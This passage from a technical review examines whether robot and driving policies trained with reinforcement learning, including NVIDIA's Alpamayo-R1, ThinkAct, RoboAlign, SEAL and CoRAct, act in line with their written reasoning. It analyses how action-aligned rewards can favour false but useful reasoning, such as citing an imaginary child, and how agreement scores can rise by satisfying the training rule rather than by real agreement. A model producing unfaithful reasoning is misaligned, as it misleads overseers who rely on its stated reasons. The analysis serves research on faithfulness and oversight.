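Adding the consistency reward raised agreement to 0.85 and cut ADE to 1.92 metres. ADE fell even though neither reward in that run measures distance from the human path, probably because the two rewards together tie the trajectory to the human driver's decision. The reasoning reward moves the stated decision towards what the driver did, and the consistency reward moves the trajectory towards the stated decision. For example, when the driver is labelled as yielding, a trajectory that matches a well-graded trace also yields.

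NVIDIA's examples fit this account. At a stop sign, the supervised model's stated plan was to slow down, stop and then accelerate, but its trajectory stopped halfway and never resumed. After training with the consistency reward, the trajectory completed the sequence. In another scene, the stated manoeuvre was to follow the car in front, but the supervised model changed lanes. The model trained with the reward kept its lane.

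Close encounters, in which the car comes dangerously near another road user, were however less frequent in the run with the lowest agreement (5.8%) than in the run with the highest (6.2%). NVIDIA's safety reward, which directly rewards safe trajectories, cut the rate from 6.2% to 3.7%, while agreement slipped from 0.85 to 0.83. Better agreement did not produce a comparable safety gain in this experiment.

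The consistency reward may still have helped by making the safety reward more effective, since NVIDIA added the rewards one after another and reports no run with the safety reward alone. It also reports no run with the consistency reward alone, which would show whether matching the trajectory to the stated manoeuvre improves driving when the reasoning isn't graded. The table gives no margins of error, so the differences between 6.9%, 5.8% and 6.2% could be partly noise.

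NVIDIA's headline 37% improvement in consistency, from 0.62 to 0.85, comes from the run without the safety reward. The run with the full combination of rewards improved consistency by 34%, and its trajectories still failed to match the text in about one case in six. All four runs used the half-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the versions NVIDIA has released.

The paper's closed-loop simulations, in which the car's actions affect what it encounters next, compare a policy that reasons with one that outputs only trajectories, so they do not isolate the effect of the consistency reward. In the October 2025 version, the close encounter rate over 75 difficult scenarios was 4.0% (±3.0) without reasoning and 3.0% (±2.0) with it. The abstract of the January 2026 revision of *Alpamayo-R1* gives a larger reduction in close encounters, 35% instead of 25%, and repeats the 37% improvement in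 consistency.

### What the agreement score measures

The October 2025 paper describes only one way to measure consistency, the matching rule that supplies the reward. It doesn't define the reported consistency score separately, but an average of that rule's zeros and ones would have the same range. If the score does use that rule, 0.85 means that 85% of the scored rollouts passed the test NVIDIA had trained the policy to pass. The reasoning grade certainly has this problem of evaluating the policy with its training reward, since the paper says the grade comes from the same critic used in training.

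Some of the improvement on the training rule may come from changes that satisfy the rule without improving agreement. The program gives 0 to traces it can't parse, so some of the 38% that failed after supervised training may have been unclear rather than contradictory. If, for example, a tenth of all traces were unparseable and training replaced them with standard phrases such as "yield" or "keep lane", the score could rise by as much as ten points even if no trajectory changed.

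Unclear wording probably isn't the main cause. Training with the reasoning reward alone brought the traces much closer to the labels, which use a small set of standard verbs. The traces should therefore have been easier to parse, but agreement still fell, so more of the failures in that run were probably real mismatches.

Human judges, or a second matching program not used in training, could separate these effects by checking the same rollouts. NVIDIA could also report how many failures came from parsing, speed and steering. The rule scores an unfamiliar verb the same as a wrong turn, although only the wrong turn is a problem for passengers.

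### The trajectory that earns the reward and the one the car drives

The flow-matching decoder produces the path the car drives. NVIDIA says that reinforcement learning uses the 128 action tokens instead, because they have explicit probabilities that GRPO can raise or lower.

The method section and timings in *Alpamayo-R1* show that the decoder never receives any action tokens, although one figure caption describes it as converting the tokens into a path. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 for a 40-token trace and under 9 for the trajectory. Writing the trajectory as tokens would take 222 milliseconds and raise the total to 312, about three times the usual limit for real-time driving.

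The paper doesn't specify whether NVIDIA computed the agreement scores from the token trajectories or the flow-matching ones, but two details suggest the tokens. NVIDIA generates training rollouts with vLLM, software for running language models, and the evaluation picks the most likely of six rollouts. Ranking rollouts by probability is easy with tokens and considerably harder with flow matching.

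If so, the 0.85 applies to trajectories that the car never drives. Reinforcement learning may still affect the driven path, because it changes the trace and the internal state that the decoder receives. A more accurate trace could lead to a better path. But the consistency reward does not adjust the decoder itself.

The order of training also matters, but the paper leaves it unclear. If NVIDIA trained the decoder before reinforcement learning and did not retrain it, the decoder would receive internal states that differ from those it was trained on. If NVIDIA retrained it afterwards, the decoder would have adapted to the new states, but only from examples that contain the labelled trace. Either way, training would not have penalised the decoder for contradicting the policy's own text.

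Token-based and flow-matching trajectories can also behave differently. In another NVIDIA comparison, models of the same size trained on the same data kept acceleration within a comfortable range in 44% of trajectories with tokens and 97% with flow matching. The token model used six learned tokens instead of 128, so the gap may differ with 128. The comparison still shows that measuring one output is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

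NVIDIA could easily make the missing measurement. For each trace, it could generate one trajectory with tokens and one with the decoder, then apply the matching rule to both and report the two scores separately. The decoder's score is the relevant one for someone who wants to rely on the car's text.

### Which released models had this training

The first public model had only supervised training, without the reinforcement learning that the paper describes, according to the FAQ in the code's documentation, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*. NVIDIA released the ten-billion-parameter model on 3 December 2025 (*Alpamayo R1 10B*, 2025) and renamed it Alpamayo 1 the following month. In April 2026, it published scripts for reinforcement learning so that users could add that stage themselves.

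*Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment*, a post by the user dedarrow on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes the kind of mismatch that the consistency reward targets. dedarrow reported that Alpamayo 1's stated manoeuvre often contradicted its path in NVIDIA's driving simulator. The model would describe nudging left past a parked car while its path curved right, causing collisions. dedarrow saw this on two hardware set-ups and asked whether NVIDIA planned to release a version trained with reinforcement learning. The post gives no failure rate, so we can't tell from it how common the problem was.

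NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1.5 on 19 March 2026. The model's training included reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026). NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* lists reasoning quality, trajectory accuracy and alignment among the model's strengths and attributes specific improvements to reinforcement learning. Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, combines a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a two-billion-parameter trajectory decoder. NVIDIA says it also used reinforcement learning on this model after initial training.

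These descriptions do not establish that either model was trained with the consistency reward. Reinforcement learning on a driving policy can use other rewards, such as those NVIDIA suggests in a guide to training Alpamayo models in simulation. These reward making progress and keeping to the lane, and neither depends on the text. "Alignment" could mean that the text agrees with the motion, or that the model drives more as people would like.

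This limits what tests of the released models can show about the reward. NVIDIA did not train Alpamayo 1 with the consistency reward, so a contradiction in that model is not evidence against the reward. Alpamayo 1.5 is more informative. When Foutter and colleagues added a cyclist to the road, the model's stated reasoning was to yield, but it steered without braking. Reinforcement learning had not removed such contradictions, but this one counts as a failure of the consistency reward only if NVIDIA used that reward to train Alpamayo 1.5.

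## Rewarding reasoning by the action it leads to

An *action-aligned reward* scores the plan or action that the policy produces after writing its reasoning trace. Unlike a consistency reward, it does not compare the text with the motion. Since GRPO scores whole rollouts, the trace also receives credit for the result. The simplest version for a car rewards only low ADE, which Foutter and colleagues use as a baseline for agreement.

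Researchers working on robot arms adopted these rewards to raise success rates, which did rise. But these rewards favour text that leads to good actions, even if the text is false.

### Scoring the path or the action tokens

Rewarding a robot for completing its task ties training to a particular simulator, so Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkAct*, scored a planned path instead. Their model writes its reasoning and then eight points on the camera image that mark where the gripper will go. They compare these points with the gripper's path in a recorded demonstration, which they extract with a detector. Since this requires only video, they could also train on clips of human hands.

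Write $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for the predicted points, with coordinates between 0 and 1, and $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_K$ for the demonstrated ones. The goal reward compares the two ends of the path:

$$r_{\text{goal}} = \tfrac12\big(f(p_1, \hat p_1) + f(p_K, \hat p_K)\big), \qquad f(p, \hat p) = \max\big(0,\; 1 - \lVert p - \hat p \rVert^2\big).$$

The trajectory reward compares the whole predicted path $\tau$ with the demonstrated path $\hat\tau$:

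$$r_{\text{traj}} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - d(\tau, \hat\tau)\big).$$

The distance $d$ is dynamic time warping, which pairs up points along the two paths before measuring how far apart they are. A path with the right shape therefore loses little if its points are unevenly spaced. The total is

$$r = 0.9\,(0.5\, r_{\text{goal}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{traj}}) + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}},$$

where the last term rewards putting the reasoning and the answer in the expected form. No term depends on what the reasoning says.

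The goal reward penalizes misses only lightly because it squares the distance. If a path starts correctly but ends 0.3 away from the target, almost a third of the image, the goal reward falls only from 1 to 0.955, which lowers the total reward by 0.02. The drop in the trajectory reward lowers the total by more. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so small differences can still determine which rollouts it reinforces.

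After reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues freeze the reasoning model and train a separate action model to imitate demonstrations. The action model receives the camera image, the instruction and a *plan latent*, which is the reasoning model's internal state for the eight points. It doesn't receive the written reasoning, but that text can still affect the motion because the reasoning model generates it before the points and has it in context when generating them. Each plan latent covers 15 interactions with the environment in one benchmark and 75 in another.

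Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAlign*, scored the movement itself. Their model reasons in text and then outputs FAST tokens, a compressed code for a short stretch of arm movement. The accuracy reward is the share of the demonstrated sequence that the model gets right before its first error:

$$r_a = \frac1m \max\{\, i : T^{\text{gen}}_{1:i} = T^{\text{target}}_{1:i} \,\}.$$

Here $m$ is the length of the demonstrated sequence, and $r_a$ is 0 if the first token is wrong. A format reward $r_f$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. The total reward is $r = (r_f + r_a)/2$. If the demonstration has ten tokens and the model gets only the first six right, then $r_a = 0.6$, and a correctly formatted output receives a total reward of $(1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8$.

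The reward gives no credit for tokens after the first error. In one published example, the model got the last three of five tokens right but the first two wrong, so its accuracy was 0 and its total reward was 0.5. The reward also treats a nearly correct movement the same as a very wrong one, because any two different tokens count as a mismatch.

### Where the gains came from

On SimplerEnv, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with varied lighting, textures and camera positions, ThinkAct raised the average success rate across three settings from 45.5% with the action model alone to 60.1% with the full system. On LIBERO, success rose from 76.8% to 84.4%.

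Most of the SimplerEnv gain came before any reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues report these results for different reward combinations:

| Training of the reasoning model | SimplerEnv success (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 56.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on question answering only | 56.9 |
| Trajectory reward, no goal reward | 59.1 |
| Goal reward, no trajectory reward | 59.2 |
| Both rewards | 60.1 |

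Conditioning on a plan from the supervised model accounted for about 11 of the 14.6 points, and the two action-aligned rewards added about three. Either reward alone produced most of those three points, which suggests that the model learns much the same thing from each.

RoboAlign's gains also depend on the point of comparison. The abstract reports improvements over supervised baselines of 17.5% on LIBERO, 18.9% on CALVIN (simulated chains of five instructions) and 106.6% on a real arm. But the result tables show that these gains are measured against Qwen2.5-VL, the vision-language model that Kim and colleagues started from, before they applied supervised training. The last column below gives the further gain from reinforcement learning after that training.

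| Benchmark | Original model | Supervised | Supervised, then RL | Gain over original | Gain over supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (success, %) | 73.9 | 78.7 | 86.8 | 17.5% | 10.3% |
| CALVIN (instructions completed in a row) | 2.16 | 1.89 | 2.57 | 18.9% | 36.0% |
| Real robot (success, %) | 32.3 | 55.2 | 66.7 | 106.6% | 20.8% |

The real-robot gain shrinks most under the fairer comparison, while the CALVIN gain grows because supervised training had worsened the CALVIN result. The gains are still large for one hour of reinforcement learning on 12,800 examples, which followed 30 hours of supervised training on 2.28 million.

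Nearly all of RoboAlign's LIBERO improvement over supervised training came from one of the benchmark's four categories, in which the scene stays the same and only the instruction changes. Success there rose from 59.0% to 87.2%. Trinh and colleagues found that written reasoning affected a robot's actions in a similar setting, where only language identifies the task, so RoboAlign's text may now guide the arm in the same way.

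But the policy that Kim and colleagues tested doesn't use the FAST tokens from the reinforcement learning stage. They froze the trained model and attached a new action head, which produces movement by diffusion, a method similar to flow matching. They trained this head from scratch on each benchmark, using the model's internal state at its 18th layer as input. They describe no step in this conversion where the policy writes a trace. The success rates therefore measure how useful the internal state is for control, and reinforcement learning never trained the head that moves the arm.

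A separate test supports this reading. Kim and colleagues divided 20 recordings of one task into 32 stages and tried to identify the stage at each moment from the model's internal state. Accuracy was 39.1% for the original model (here Qwen3-VL, a later version), 43.2% after supervised training and 69.8% after reinforcement learning. Training the model to reason towards correct tokens had apparently made it represent the task's progress more precisely. Chen and colleagues saw a similar benefit from training on reasoning text that the policy never wrote at run time.

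Using reinforcement learning mattered more than which target it rewarded. All three rewards improved the same supervised model, which had a 78.7% success rate on LIBERO. Rewarding correct multiple-choice answers about the arm's direction raised the rate to 83.6%, ThinkAct's path reward to 85.1%, and rewarding the tokens to 86.8%. The path version had only 6,000 examples, so the comparison is not quite fair. Further supervised training on paired traces and actions, with as many examples as the token reward, lowered success to 67.7%. Those pairs came from a different robot dataset, and Kim and colleagues suspect that imitation transferred badly.

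### Keeping the text that predicts the demonstration

Researchers can also select useful reasoning without a reward. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo et al., Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) introduces R&B-EnCoRe, a method that filters the training traces before the final policy learns from them.

It starts with up to seven kinds of text for each demonstration of a robot arm, such as the plan, the visible objects, the next movement and an explanation of that movement. Ganai and colleagues delete kinds at random to get many different combinations. They then train one model to do two jobs. As the *prior* $p$, it sees only the scene and writes a trace and an action, as a policy would. As the *posterior* $q$, it sees the scene and the demonstrated action $a^*$ and writes a trace that leads up to it. The posterior proposes several traces for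 each demonstration, and each gets the weight

$$w(z) = \frac{p(z, a^* \mid o)}{q(z \mid o, a^*)} = p(a^* \mid z, o)\,\cdot\,\frac{p(z \mid o)}{q(z \mid o, a^*)}.$$

The probability $p(a^* \mid z, o)$ is high when the trace helps the model predict what the demonstrator did. The fraction is low when the trace is much easier to write after seeing the action, so it reduces the weight of traces that rely on the kind of hindsight Peng and colleagues measured. The method samples one trace in proportion to the weights and trains a new policy on the result.

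After training on the refined traces, a real robot arm that acted without writing any text succeeded in 94 of 117 trials, compared with 74 when the traces contained every kind of text and 62 when they contained none. In driving, the average collision rate over three seconds was 0.30% with the refined traces, 0.38% with every kind of text, and 0.49% with none. On LIBERO-90, the policy trained on refined traces wrote half as many tokens as the one trained on every kind of text and succeeded slightly more often (79.5% against 78.6%).

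Traces are drawn at random in proportion to their weights, so weaker text is sometimes kept. If two traces have weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the second is drawn a third of the time. Ganai and colleagues prove that, on average, the weights favour a kind of text by exactly as much as it improves the prediction of the demonstrated action. Text that improves the prediction therefore becomes more common, text that worsens it becomes rarer, and text that has no effect keeps its original share.

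They tested this by adding subjective remarks about the weather to the traces of legged and wheeled robots. In their navigation experiments, they delete each kind of text half the time, so a neutral remark should have stayed in about half of the traces. The weather remarks stayed in 36.7% of the refined traces, so they were probably slightly distracting, and the filter only partly removed them.

The method also removed text that an overseer might want. On LIBERO-90, it favoured short statements of the next movement and subtask over explanations of them, which Ganai and colleagues call redundant justifications. The explanations may well have been redundant for predicting the movement, but they would include information such as whether the robot is avoiding someone's hand.

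### Useful text and true text

What an action-aligned reward does to a sentence depends on the average reward of the actions that follow it:

$$V(z) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p(a \mid z, o)}\big[\,r(a)\,\big].$$

Apart from chance, training makes a trace more common if its $V$ is above the average for that scene and less common if it is below. Whether the trace is true matters only through its effect on the action.

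Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing, with no traffic light in sight, and tends to brake a little late. The reward is 1 for a good stop and 0 otherwise. With invented success rates, and a policy that writes each of five traces equally often, the average is 64%:

| Trace | True of the scene | Good stops | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop for the pedestrian" | Yes | 70% | +6 |
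| "It is sunny. Stop for the pedestrian" | Yes, partly idle | 70% | +6 |
| "Stop for the red light" | No | 70% | +6 |
| "Stop for the child running into the road" | No | 90% | +26 |
| "The road is clear, keep going" | No | 20% | −44 |

Training discourages the claim that the road is clear because it leads to bad driving. Citing the imaginary red light earns as much reward as citing the real pedestrian, as it did under the match reward alone. Training most strongly encourages citing the imaginary child, because the alarming description makes the car brake earlier, which corrects a weakness in its driving. That false sentence is rewarded only because the car responds to it, so making the car's actions depend on its reasoning does not guarantee that the reasoning is true.

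There is still good reason to expect these rewards to make some statements more accurate, especially those about where an object is or which object to pick up, because an error there usually spoils the action. When the motion depends on the text, false statements will often cause bad actions, and a true description is likely to be the most useful one across thousands of different scenes. For example, a policy that invented a child at every crossing would brake hard needlessly at many of them. ThinkAct's penalty for drift also keeps the text closer to the supervised model's. The argument is much weaker for the reason behind an action, since several reasons can justify the same stop.

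The published examples support both parts of this argument. In one ThinkAct demonstration, the robot drops a box while moving it to a basket. The model outputs a statement that the box has fallen and plans a new path, and the robot picks the box up again. A plan that assumed the box was still in the gripper would have failed, so the reward somewhat favors stating correctly that it fell. But Huang and colleagues had given the model a short video instead of the usual single image, so the new path could have come directly from the video, without depending on the written statement. They also acknowledge that the model can still base its plans on hallucinated object properties and spatial relations.

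RoboAlign's text became more specific during reinforcement learning. Earlier traces mostly gave a general plan, while later ones added details, such as that the gripper was already aligned with the cloth and ready to pick it up. Kim and colleagues describe this as a new element of situational awareness. Such remarks would help an overseer if they were accurate, but the reward covers only the format and the action tokens. A rollout containing this remark would receive the full reward even if the gripper were misaligned, as long as the action tokens matched the demonstration.

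### Testing the reasoning separately

Some control researchers share this concern. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) note that rewarding language models for correct answers can raise accuracy without making the reasoning faithful or causally important. They conclude that "improved action prediction alone does not certify good reasoning".

Wu, Matsushima and Ota test whether a second model can use the same reasoning. The policy produces *continuous thoughts*, which are vectors of numbers instead of words. A slowly updated copy of the policy must predict the demonstrated movement from these thoughts, and its error is added to the training loss. On LIBERO-PRO, which alters the objects, layouts and instructions of LIBERO tasks, average success was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for the widely used policy $\pi_{0.5}$. Success with moved objects or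 changed tasks fell when they removed either the second-model term or the thoughts themselves.

These results suggest that the thoughts help with control. They don't measure how often a policy writes false or idle sentences, because this policy doesn't write sentences. The copy also receives the images and the instruction, so it could predict the movement well while barely using the thoughts, much as a policy under the joint loss can ignore its labelled trace. Even if the thoughts were sentences, a false one, such as a mention of an imaginary child, could help the second model as much as it helped the first.

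A more direct remedy is to check the stated reasoning against what happens. In *Bridging Physical Reasoning and Task Generalization via Visual Action Outcome Reasoning Alignment*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, Ko, Chen and colleagues did this for physics puzzles. They trained on PHYRE, a benchmark in which the player places a ball in a two-dimensional scene and a simulator shows the outcome. They report that vision-language models trained only on success fail to generalise in two ways. The models write reasoning that contradicts the physics, and they act in ways that don't match their reasoning.

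Their method, VAORA, translates both the trace and the visual observations into a common set of symbols, so that a program can compare them. The *visual alignment reward* scores what the trace says about the scene, whatever the model then does. The *visual-action alignment reward* scores what it says about the consequences of the action, with one term for collisions and one for placement. The second reward enters through the product

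$$r_{\text{DQN}} \cdot (1 + R_{\text{collision}} + R_{\text{placement}}),$$

where $r_{\text{DQN}}$ is the probability of success as estimated by an agent already trained on these puzzles. This gives the model partial credit for a promising attempt, which a plain pass or fail would not.

Ko and colleagues trained a model on PHYRE alone and report that it generalised to new PHYRE tasks, to another puzzle environment, Virtual Tool, and to questions about physical scenes in the CRAFT benchmark. None of these involves controlling a robot. Translating a trace into symbols is also far easier for a puzzle with a few plain shapes than for a street scene.

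VAORA penalises an imaginary object even when the action succeeds, which a reward for good actions alone would not do. But the multiplication makes accuracy count for less when the action is likely to fail, which is when an overseer most needs an accurate prediction. Suppose that each alignment term is either 0 or 1. An attempt with an 80% chance of success receives a reward of 2.4 if its description of the consequences scores 1 on both terms, and 0.8 if it scores 0 on both. With a 10% chance of success, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.1. Accuracy therefore adds 1.6 to the reward in the first case and only 0.2 in the second.

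## Training the action to follow a fixed plan

A robot can follow its written plan more closely without further training if it samples several actions, predicts where each one leads, and executes one whose result fits the plan. Wu and colleagues built SEAL, which does this for a robot arm that writes its next step, such as "pick up the soup", and then moves until it is ready to write again. A later method, CoRAct, trains the policy in advance to choose actions that fit the plan, so one sample is enough. Both methods leave the plan unchanged, so they can improve agreement only by changing the action.

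### Choosing an action that carries out the plan

Wu and colleagues define the *embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap* as the mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome of the actions that follow it. They express it as a loss:

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{align}}(o_{t:t+H},\, z)\big].$$

Here $o_{t:t+H}$ is what the robot observes while it carries out the step, and $R_{\text{align}}$ measures whether those observations meet the goal in the plan $z$. The expectation averages over the actions the policy might sample and their possible outcomes. Despite the name, this defines whether the action agrees with the plan, not whether it depends on the plan. The definition is stricter than NVIDIA's matching rule in one respect, because it requires the stated result as well as the stated movement. An arm that reaches for the soup and misses has only made the movement.

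Training can't minimise this loss directly, since gradients don't pass through the physical world. SEAL searches for a good action instead:

1. The policy samples ten action sequences for the same plan. Each one lasts until the policy is ready to write again.
2. A simulator runs each sequence in its own copy of the scene.
3. GPT-4o compares images from before and after with the plan and answers yes or no. The robot executes the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

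The table gives success rates for a policy trained on the largest of three datasets, with 50 trials per task.

| Test | Without selection (%) | With selection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89 | 97 |
| Rephrased instructions | 86 | 95 |
| Objects described differently | 81 | 91 |
| Objects added or replaced | 91 | 98 |
| New background and camera angle | 25 | 45 |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 38 | 53 |

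Selection works only if at least one of the ten candidates is good. If each candidate has a 10% chance of success, ten independent samples include a success 65% of the time. If each has a 1% chance, that falls to about 10%. One of the new combinations was to put the soup and the butter in the basket, when the policy had seen each of these items only in other pairings. With the largest dataset, selection raised success on this task from 42% to 60%. With the smallest, the policy succeeded 2% of the time without selection and never with it. Across all the new combinations, success with the smallest dataset went from 18% without selection to 16% with it.

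These experiments ran in simulation, and the simulator that predicted the outcomes was a copy of the one that scored the robot. After GPT-4o accepted a sequence, the system set every copy to that sequence's final state. In effect, the policy had up to ten attempts at each step, and only the accepted one counted. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital replica to make the predictions, and either would sometimes be wrong. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, mostly about whether the gripper is touching an object and about partly hidden objects.

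Sampling ten sequences instead of one raised the average computing time per control step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. A real robot would wait longer than this average suggests, because it could not start on a step until at least one GPT-4o answer had arrived, and each query takes 7 to 10 seconds.

### A faster verifier

A verifier trained for the job can be much faster. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, trained one called CoVer by *contrastive learning*. One network turns the camera image and the instruction into a vector $f$, and another turns a short stretch of arm movement into a vector $v$. For a batch of $B$ recorded examples, write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between the image and instruction of example $i$ and the movement of example $j$. The loss, called InfoNCE, is

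$$L = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

A contrastive loss trains the verifier to match each image and instruction with the movement recorded with them, rather than with the other movements in the batch. Those other movements serve as examples of mismatches, so nobody has to record failures. But many come from different scenes and tasks, which makes them easy to rule out. A verifier can therefore do well on this matching task and still miss a small error, such as a grip slightly too far to the left.

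At run time, another model rewrites the user's instruction in eight ways, and the policy samples five actions for each. CoVer scores all 40 actions against the original instruction, picks the wording with the best average, and executes the best action for that wording. On familiar simulated tasks with deliberately awkward instructions, the underlying policy succeeded 41.5% of the time. Training it on rephrased instructions raised this to 44%, and adding the verifier raised it to 65.5%. On unfamiliar tasks, success rose from 29.7% for the original policy to 62% with both changes.

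The verifier adds only about 8 milliseconds, but sampling many actions takes longer. Generating and checking 16 candidate actions took 453 milliseconds on one graphics card, compared with 63 milliseconds for one.

CoVer checks whether an action matches the user's instruction, so an action can score high without matching the policy's reasoning trace. The same loss could train a verifier to compare actions with traces, given recordings that include a trace for each movement.

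### Whether the text or the action changes

With selection, the text stays fixed while the system looks for a suitable action. In training, the policy can also raise agreement by changing what it writes. The probability of agreement is

$$\Pr(\text{agree} \mid o) = \sum_z p(z \mid o) \sum_a p(a \mid z, o)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ carries out } z],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the action does what the trace says and 0 otherwise. Either probability can change. Suppose an arm faces two identical cups and, before training, moves left 80% of the time whatever it writes. With invented numbers:

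| | Writes "left" | Moves left after "left" | Moves left after "right" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Only the text changes | 100% | 80% | (never writes it) | 80% |
| Only the action changes | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Agreement rises by 30 points in both the second and third rows. In the second, the arm moves exactly as it did before, and the policy has only learned to write plans that predict what the arm usually does. In the third, the policy has learned to go right when the plan calls for it. A reward that can change both the text and the actions, like NVIDIA's consistency reward, can produce either result, and the agreement score alone doesn't show which. When the text is frozen, agreement can rise only if the actions change, as in the third row.

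Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, took the opposite approach and trained only the text. In their system, one model breaks an instruction such as "put all the blocks in a vertical line" into smaller steps, and a second model turns each step into a short movement. They first train a scoring model with an InfoNCE loss, which pulls the vector for an image and a movement towards the vector for the text that describes the movement. The system then samples several pairs of text and movement, and the scoring model picks the best pair $y_c$ and the worst pair $y_r$. A preference loss called SimPO makes the better one more likely:

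$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r) - \gamma\big), \qquad r(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $|y|$ is the length of the output, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ sets how large a margin the better output should have. The loss updates only the model that writes the steps. The movement can still change because the second model reads the new text, but how the second model responds to a given text stays fixed. If it tends to push the green block whatever the text, the easiest way for the first model to improve is to write "push the green block".

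The results are weak. The average movement error was 0.164 before this training and 0.163 after. The text's ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with human descriptions, fell from 0.405 to 0.300, while a measure of similarity in meaning barely changed. The training lasted only 100 steps, at a very low learning rate. Wulff and colleagues compare the system's text and movements with human ones, but they report no score for whether the text and movements agree with each other more than before. The movement model may also have been too poor for the purpose. Even when it received the correct text, the direction of its movements barely correlated with that of human movements.

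### Steering the decoder's starting noise

*From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents CoRAct, which trains only the action side. CoRAct starts by jointly training the three parts of a single model with supervision. The first part writes a plan. The second uses flow matching to produce the next eight steps of arm movement, with the plan in its context. The third predicts what the camera will show after a given movement. This third part doesn't receive the plan, so it can't simply place the gripper at the position given in the plan.

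The plan consists of numbers that specify how far the gripper should move and turn, whether it should be open or closed, and the pixel where it should appear afterwards, called the *waypoint*. Zhang and colleagues freeze all three parts after joint supervision.

With the plan fixed, the action can still change because a flow-matching decoder starts from random noise. For a given scene and plan, the same noise always leads to the same action, so choosing the noise determines the action. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea for robots by training a small network to pick the noise while leaving the large policy unchanged. In some cases, success on a real robot rose from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 attempts.

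A decoder normally draws its noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, whatever the scene. CoRAct replaces this with a distribution that a small network chooses:

$$q_\phi(\epsilon \mid h) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\phi(h),\, \operatorname{diag}(\sigma_\phi^2(h))\big).$$

Here $h$ is the frozen model's internal state after it processes the scene and the plan, and $\phi$ denotes the weights of the small network, the only weights that training changes. For each recorded scene and its plan, CoRAct samples eight noise vectors, and the decoder turns each into a candidate action. CoRAct then scores the candidates with two rewards.

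The *movement reward* compares the candidate $a_i$ with the movement in the plan:

$$R_i^{\text{mov}} = -\sum_{k} \lambda_k\, \frac{\lVert M_k(a_i) - m^k \rVert}{\tau_k}.$$

The sum has one term each for position, rotation and gripper. In each term, $M_k(a_i)$ is the candidate's overall movement of that kind and $m^k$ is the planned value. The constants $\tau_k$ put centimetres and degrees on a common scale, and the weights $\lambda_k$ set how much each term counts.

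The *waypoint reward* concerns the expected result. The frozen model predicts the camera image after the candidate movement, and a separate detector finds the gripper in that image at pixel $\hat u_i$. If the plan puts the gripper at pixel $u$, the reward is

$$R_i^{\text{vis}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \hat u_i - u \rVert}{\tau_u}\right).$$

With an invented $\tau_u$ of 5 pixels, a miss of 6 pixels earns 0.30 and a miss of half a pixel earns 0.90.

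The total is $R_i = R_i^{\text{mov}} + \lambda_{\text{vis}} R_i^{\text{vis}}$, and the advantage $A_i$ is the total minus the group's mean, as in *Alpamayo-R1*. Training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \bar\rho_i A_i\big) + \beta\, \mathcal{H}(q_\phi), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{q_\phi(\epsilon_i \mid h)}{q_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(\epsilon_i \mid h)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is how much more likely the noise $\epsilon_i$ has become since CoRAct sampled it, and $\bar\rho_i$ is the same ratio clipped to a narrow range, which limits the size of each update. The last term rewards entropy, or variety in the noise. At run time, the model writes its own plan, samples one noise vector and decodes one action, without a simulator or verifier.

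Steering can reach only actions that the frozen decoder can produce, and Wagenmaker and colleagues note that there is no guarantee that every useful action has a noise input that produces it. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (Simsir and Oguz, 2026) adds that replacing the noise distribution can also cause two other problems. The new noise can drift into values that were rare in the decoder's training, which makes its actions erratic, and the policy can collapse into a few behaviours. Simsir and Oguz instead add a small learned shift $\Delta$ to ordinary noise and keep the average of $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ below a fixed limit.

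CoRAct's entropy term works against collapse, but no term in its objective pulls the mean of the noise back towards zero. Zhang and colleagues don't report how far the mean moved, though their success rates show no sign of a breakdown.

### How much agreement and success improved

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement on recordings that they had held out from training:

| Rewards | Position error (cm) | Rotation error (degrees) | Gripper agreement (%) | Waypoint error (pixels) |
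|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.401 | 0.534 | 69.8 | 5.998 |
| Movement | 0.209 | 0.478 | 87.7 | 2.904 |
| Waypoint | 0.232 | 0.494 | 85.2 | 2.706 |
| Both | 0.171 | 0.420 | 91.8 | 0.542 |

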